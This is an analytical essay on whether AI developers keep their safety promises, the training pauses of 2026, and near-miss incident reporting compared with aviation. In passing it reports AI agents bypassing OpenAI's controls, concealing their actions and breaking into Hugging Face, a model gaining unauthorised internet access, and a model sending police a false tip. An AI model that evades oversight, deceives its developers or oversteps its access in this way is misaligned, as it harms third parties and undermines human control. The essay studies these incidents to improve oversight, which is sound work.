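Catastrophes are rare, but developers often make promises, and how they treat those promises is evidence of conduct. The table below includes promises that a developer made publicly before 2026, that outsiders could at least partly check, and whose date has since passed or whose condition has since been met. It includes one promise from each of three developers that would have required a significant sacrifice to keep. For comparison, it also includes OpenAI's promise about GPT-2, which required little sacrifice.

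| Promise | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: discuss the GPT-2 decision again in six months | Kept, in August 2019 | None needed |
| OpenAI, July 2023: give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI | Never kept, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024 | OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment |
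| Anthropic, September 2023: pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities | Changed in February 2026, when a new policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did | Stopping alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |
| Google, July 2023: publish safety reports with significant new models | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in March 2025, with a report in April | Google called the March version experimental |

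Four promises are far too few to estimate how often developers keep their word, and choosing ones that are hard to keep makes the record look worse than it would if every small promise were included. Anthropic also disputes that its change weakened its commitment to safe development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Companies seem better at keeping promises to publish something, at least eventually. At a summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The deadline probably helped, although some companies evidently missed it. However, a company can still rewrite its framework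 after publishing it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company's revisions to its safety framework should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but should follow competitive events and become more permissive if it is drifting. Anthropic's change of February 2026 looks more like drift by this test, since the company justified it by what rivals might do. A clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025 also looks more like drift, since it lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

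OpenAI's current rewrite looks more like learning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links it to the break-in and to the hacking ability of Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing to release. According to Axios, much of the old text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But a rewrite prompted by new information can still loosen the rules, so the test also requires comparing the old thresholds with the new ones.

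### The pauses of 2026

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI promised to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and dangers shifted. In August 2026 it did slow down, and Fortune covered the announcement the same day in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework.

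Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the slowdown kept a significant number of projects on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised its safety team a similar share of its computing, though the two percentages measure different things.

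It is hard to tell how much this pause reflects good conduct, because even a careless company has good reasons to stop for two weeks after a public break-in. The pause also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. By September 11, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

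OpenAI paused a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The episode counts against the company because its containment failed again only weeks after the first repairs, but also in its favor because this time the company stopped both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models.

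Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of conduct than a pause right after a break-in, although Anthropic's own break-ins had been public for four months.

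The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in its response to Amodei that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day per week of delay. The effect is probably this small partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The estimate is a reason not to expect much extra safety from the postponement itself, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. The delay could also still have been expensive for the company.

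### Safety cases and outsiders on the inside

Before a release, Waymo sets out its argument for safety in a safety case, a method the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

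A safety case can still rest on little more than a clean record. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise proposals in which a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour, and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout the design, not because the test planes didn't crash. They want safety cases to begin with a system's development and continue until its retirement. OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism, since they apply during training and cover how staff work and investigate misbehaviour.

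The company would still be judging its own argument. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues recommend that the people who can halt a release not report to those under pressure to ship it. They also want staff to put safety objections in writing and get written replies.

Outside assessors can check some of this if they have enough access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI inside the company. Each developer decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

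Newer arrangements give the assessors more freedom. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each publishes independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

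Limits on publication matter most when a report contains nothing alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor would find a serious lapse at 80% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones. If the assessor can publish everything, a report without a serious lapse has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (90% divided by 20%) in favour of the company being careful. If companies keep half of the lapses out of the reports, the ratio falls to about 1.6 (95% divided by 60%). Narrow redactions should weaken this evidence much less, especially if each report states how many passages the company removed and why. A delay may do more harm than a redaction if the model goes on sale before the report comes out.

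### Cheap promises and costly ones

How a company behaves when little is at stake predicts how it will behave under pressure only if the same things drive both. Suppose a steadfast company keeps 90% of its promises regardless of the sacrifice required, while an opportunistic one keeps 90% of those that require little sacrifice but only 30% of those that require a lot. Seeing a company keep ten low-sacrifice promises in a row would not help an observer tell which kind it is. Seeing it keep one high-sacrifice promise would favour the steadfast kind by 3 to 1, and seeing it break one would favour the opportunistic kind by 7 to 1.

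OpenAI handled GPT-2 well, but it sacrificed little by holding back a research model that more than five other groups had already replicated by August 2019. Its 2023 promise of computing power for its safety team was a harder test, because the team was competing with products for a scarce resource. Anthropic changed its promise to pause before any pause took place, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept the original. The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far that these companies will make real sacrifices for safety. But they lasted weeks, and a company that believed it was close to a decisive lead over its rivals would have far more to lose by stopping.

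The people who made a promise may also have left by the time it becomes hard to keep. Nolan reports that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on superhuman AI, left in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said later that year that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. Such departures make a company's past conduct a poorer guide to its future conduct, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of its staff.

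It may be easier to change the pressure on a company than to predict how it will respond. A law can increase the penalty for breaking some promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework (OpenAI, 2026) linking its safety practices to new rules in California and the European Union, though some of those practices go further than the law requires and so remain voluntary.

An agreement among rivals could make promises easier to keep. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers in September, and that agreement might be hard to reach. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing an agreed level of capability. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive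 disadvantage, which shared rules would reduce. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how to pass the check, so developers can't yet keep or break it.

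## Near-miss reporting in aviation and in AI law

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had its own programme for reporting such events and warned its pilots, but had no way to warn TWA's pilots.

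### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, and has received about two million.

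The reporter describes what happened and writes their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back, and remove anything in the report that would identify the reporter. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the anonymous reports go into a public database.

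FAA rules forbid using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the stamped strip, though the FAA can still put the violation on record. This works only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

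### Why report counts are not rates

Suppose pilots report 200 cases of a certain runway error one year and 400 the next. The error may have become twice as common, or pilots may have become twice as willing to report it. We can safely conclude only that the error happened at least 200 times in the first year and at least 400 in the second, if each report describes a different event. The protection also affects the counts, because a pilot who thinks the FAA noticed a mistake has the most to gain from filing. The reports therefore probably over-represent mistakes that radar picks up.

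The same problem affects public lists of AI incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026 and drawn from 17 kinds of source, with duplicates merged. In 184 of the records (38%), someone suffered real harm. That share reflects where the records came from more than how dangerous agents are.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
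|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in actual use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure that no attacker provoked | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

If researchers had published no vulnerabilities or demonstrations, the share with real harm would have been 89% (179 of 202) instead of 38%, even though every agent would have behaved the same.

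A single prolific source can also shift the share of records that involve real harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, that share was 24%. Leaving out the largest source, a website run by one independent researcher, raises it to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the registry's records can't show that it is. In the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Most of the records about assistants, though, are vulnerability disclosures, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

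The registry also can't show how well safeguards work, because people seldom report it when a safeguard works. The sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information about what the safeguards did. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they choose and label events. They recommend using the registry to find kinds of failure that tests leave out. For example, one widely used set of 1,054 test cases consists entirely of attacks, so it includes nothing like the 92 failures that no attacker provoked.

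### The close encounters before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided as the airliner was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Six weeks later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published a count of earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport. The count covered 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024.

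| Separation | Encounters | Per month | One for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 62 flights |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 11,100 flights |

Unlike a count of voluntary reports, this count can be divided by the number of flights to give a rate. It also includes encounters that nobody had a reason to report. Many of them broke no rule, because controllers could let a helicopter pass close to an airliner if the helicopter pilot agreed to see and avoid it.

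As with the shuttle's damaged seals, the count alone couldn't show how likely a disaster was. If 85 very close encounters pass without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a collision in each is at most 3.5%. At 26 such encounters a year, that still allows nearly one collision a year. The layout of the airspace was more informative, because a helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling could pass 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the runways.

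The FAA could also have used the count to check a remedy quickly. If it had moved the helicopter route, about six weeks without a very close encounter would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. Detecting a fall in collisions could have taken decades.

In January 2026 the NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route too close to a landing path, had not regularly reviewed its routes and available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The NTSB also found that one controller was doing two jobs that night, that the helicopter was above its altitude limit, and that its crew did not keep clear of the airliner after saying they could see it.

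The NTSB listed a lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The FAA's formal safety management procedures should have led to changes, but the agency had not followed them fully. Close encounters happened about 13 times a day, which probably encouraged the same normalisation of deviance as at NASA. As with the warning from Davis-Besse, nobody acted on the data in time to prevent the accident.

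### What AI developers have to report

AI companies have no equivalent of ASRS, but several governments now have rules about reporting serious incidents. The table shows these rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | What to report | To whom | How fast | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage, and some deception by models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only some deception | Partly covered |
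| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Essentially the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | Not required | Unclear |
| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials, through a process announced in October | Immediately | Only in voluntary guidance | Covered by that guidance |

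The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has to report a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also has to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only reportable event that need not harm anyone. A developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

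Developers have to say whether an incident involved internal use of the model. Large developers also have to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack. Starting in 2027, the public will learn about them mainly through a yearly summary that omits names and details that would compromise security or trade secrets.

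New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadline also starts earlier. California's runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A company in New York therefore has less room to delay its report while it investigates until it is certain. New York's reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

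The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, meaning deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance isn't binding. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the act, gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

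No federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report a break-out, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026, however, the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, got the job of designing a process for these disclosures. It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply.

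At about the same time, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if this happens during development and affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition comes closest to what aviation collects. It excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because those are a different problem with different remedies.

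### How the rules handled the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in was close to what these laws were meant to catch, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The decision makes sense for the parts of the law that require harm, since nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to apply. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls and some concealed what they were doing, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. Whether the clause applies would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the law's only clause about precursors, and since it leaves this case in doubt, the law isn't much use for collecting them.

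New York's law would probably have given the same result. It shares a definition with California's law, and Fischer and Presta write that no break-out so far has clearly met that definition.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required it to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Europe's rules therefore produced more information than California's, but this was partly because OpenAI chose to report.

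Under the federal definition, the break-in was clearly a control incident, and so was the unauthorised internet access that one OpenAI team had seen in late May. A binding rule with that definition and a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by about the start of June, nearly six weeks before the break-in. The rule might not have prevented anything, since the team would first have had to recognise that what it saw was reportable, and officials would have had to act on the report. But the leaders who had to sign the report would at least have learned what the team knew.

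Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

Reporting deadlines have a limited effect because they start only when somebody notices the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline could have brought the report forward by a few days, but it would not have shortened the roughly two months before detection. Faster reporting would have made more difference in Australia, where an agent breached the government's Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation.

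### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief on these gaps, Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, their victims and government testers, not through the mandatory reporting systems. The table pairs each of the brief's recommendations with a case that illustrates the need for it.

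| GovAI's recommendation | A case that illustrates the need |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet weeks before they broke into Hugging Face |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Anthropic revised its first explanation of its incidents within weeks |
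| Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible | Hugging Face announced a break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Pilots were reluctant to report to the FAA until NASA took over |
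| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen, and share the lessons | United's warning never reached TWA's pilots |

The recommendation to include near misses is probably the most important, because without them the reporting systems will be almost empty until something terrible happens. The last recommendation, to act on the reports, is the easiest to neglect, as the Washington case shows. Collecting reports is visible and fairly cheap, while acting on them can mean moving a helicopter route or delaying a model's release.

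GovAI's proposals also depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little without preserved data, and a safe harbour for reporting near misses is of little use if nobody has to fix the problems reported.

### Objections to wide reporting

A broad definition of near misses could produce more reports than officials can read, so they would have to decide which to read first. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a near miss, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would have produced about 4,800 reports from that company alone. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count this sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

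Other industries have managed the problem by sorting reports by severity. The NTSB's stricter definition cut 15,214 encounters to 85, and nuclear regulators find about ten precursors a year among many more event reports. AI developers could report the worst near misses within days and the rest as monthly counts. The federal guidance recommends severity scores but lists developing them as future work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical settings, also discusses combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary reporting.

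Legal exposure is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report can set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's actions against OpenAI show that the danger is real. The state's attorney general subpoenaed the company over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November, after the break-in, which California did not require OpenAI to report, the attorney general sued the company, claiming that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

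*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also describes a kind of bond that developers pay upfront and get back gradually as long as they participate in good faith.

Aviation's protections for people who report near misses don't transfer directly to AI. NASA's system protects individuals from penalties that the government would otherwise impose, and it excludes accidents. An AI developer may mainly fear a lawsuit from a company whose systems its agent broke into. Blocking that lawsuit would leave the victim to bear the loss. A fairer safe harbour would waive regulatory fines for near misses and for harms reported promptly, but still let victims sue using evidence from sources other than the developer's report.

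The AI laws also lack the separation that aviation has between NASA and the FAA. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and may share incident reports with other parts of government, so a company must assume that the enforcer will read what it sends. In New York, a separate office will receive the reports, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new team that will enforce the same law.

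Security is a reason to limit who sees the reports. An attacker, or a future model trained on a full account of how an agent escaped, could learn which weakness to exploit. But if only the government sees the account, other developers won't know to fix the same weakness, just as TWA didn't know about United's near miss in 1974. NASA publishes reports without names, which works well because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so a detailed description of an incident would often identify the company. It may be better to give other developers the technical details privately once the flaw is fixed, and to accept that they will guess which company had it.

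### Ten near misses against none

The remaining objection is that a reporting system can punish the companies that use it most honestly. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies and people a reason not to report, and that there are still no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents. Journalists and customers may also assume that the developer reporting the most incidents is the worst one.

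Suppose developer A reports ten near misses in a year and developer B reports none. Both run similar agents on similar work about equally often. An auditor has secretly planted 20 realistic fake near misses in each company's records. A's staff find and report 17 of them, and B's staff find one.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real near misses reported | 10 | 0 |
| Planted near misses reported, out of 20 | 17 | 1 |
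| Detection rate | 85% | 5% |
| 95% upper bound on near misses per year | 20 | 60 |

As with Anthropic's transcripts, the bound is the highest average number of reports consistent with the count, divided by the detection rate. That average is 17 for ten reports and 3 for none. (This treats the detection rates as exact, although 20 planted cases only measure them roughly.)

B could therefore be having three times the highest number of near misses consistent with A's record, or none at all, since B's record contains almost no information. A also has the advantage of knowing about ten problems it can fix.

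If B had also found 17 of the planted cases, its upper bound would be 3.5 near misses a year, and it would almost certainly be the safer company even though it reported fewer near misses.

If regulators fined developers for every near miss they reported, A would pay ten fines and B none, and A's cheapest way to reduce its fines would be to search its transcripts less often. Regulators could instead penalise developers for failing to report near misses that an audit finds, which would give B a reason to start looking for them.
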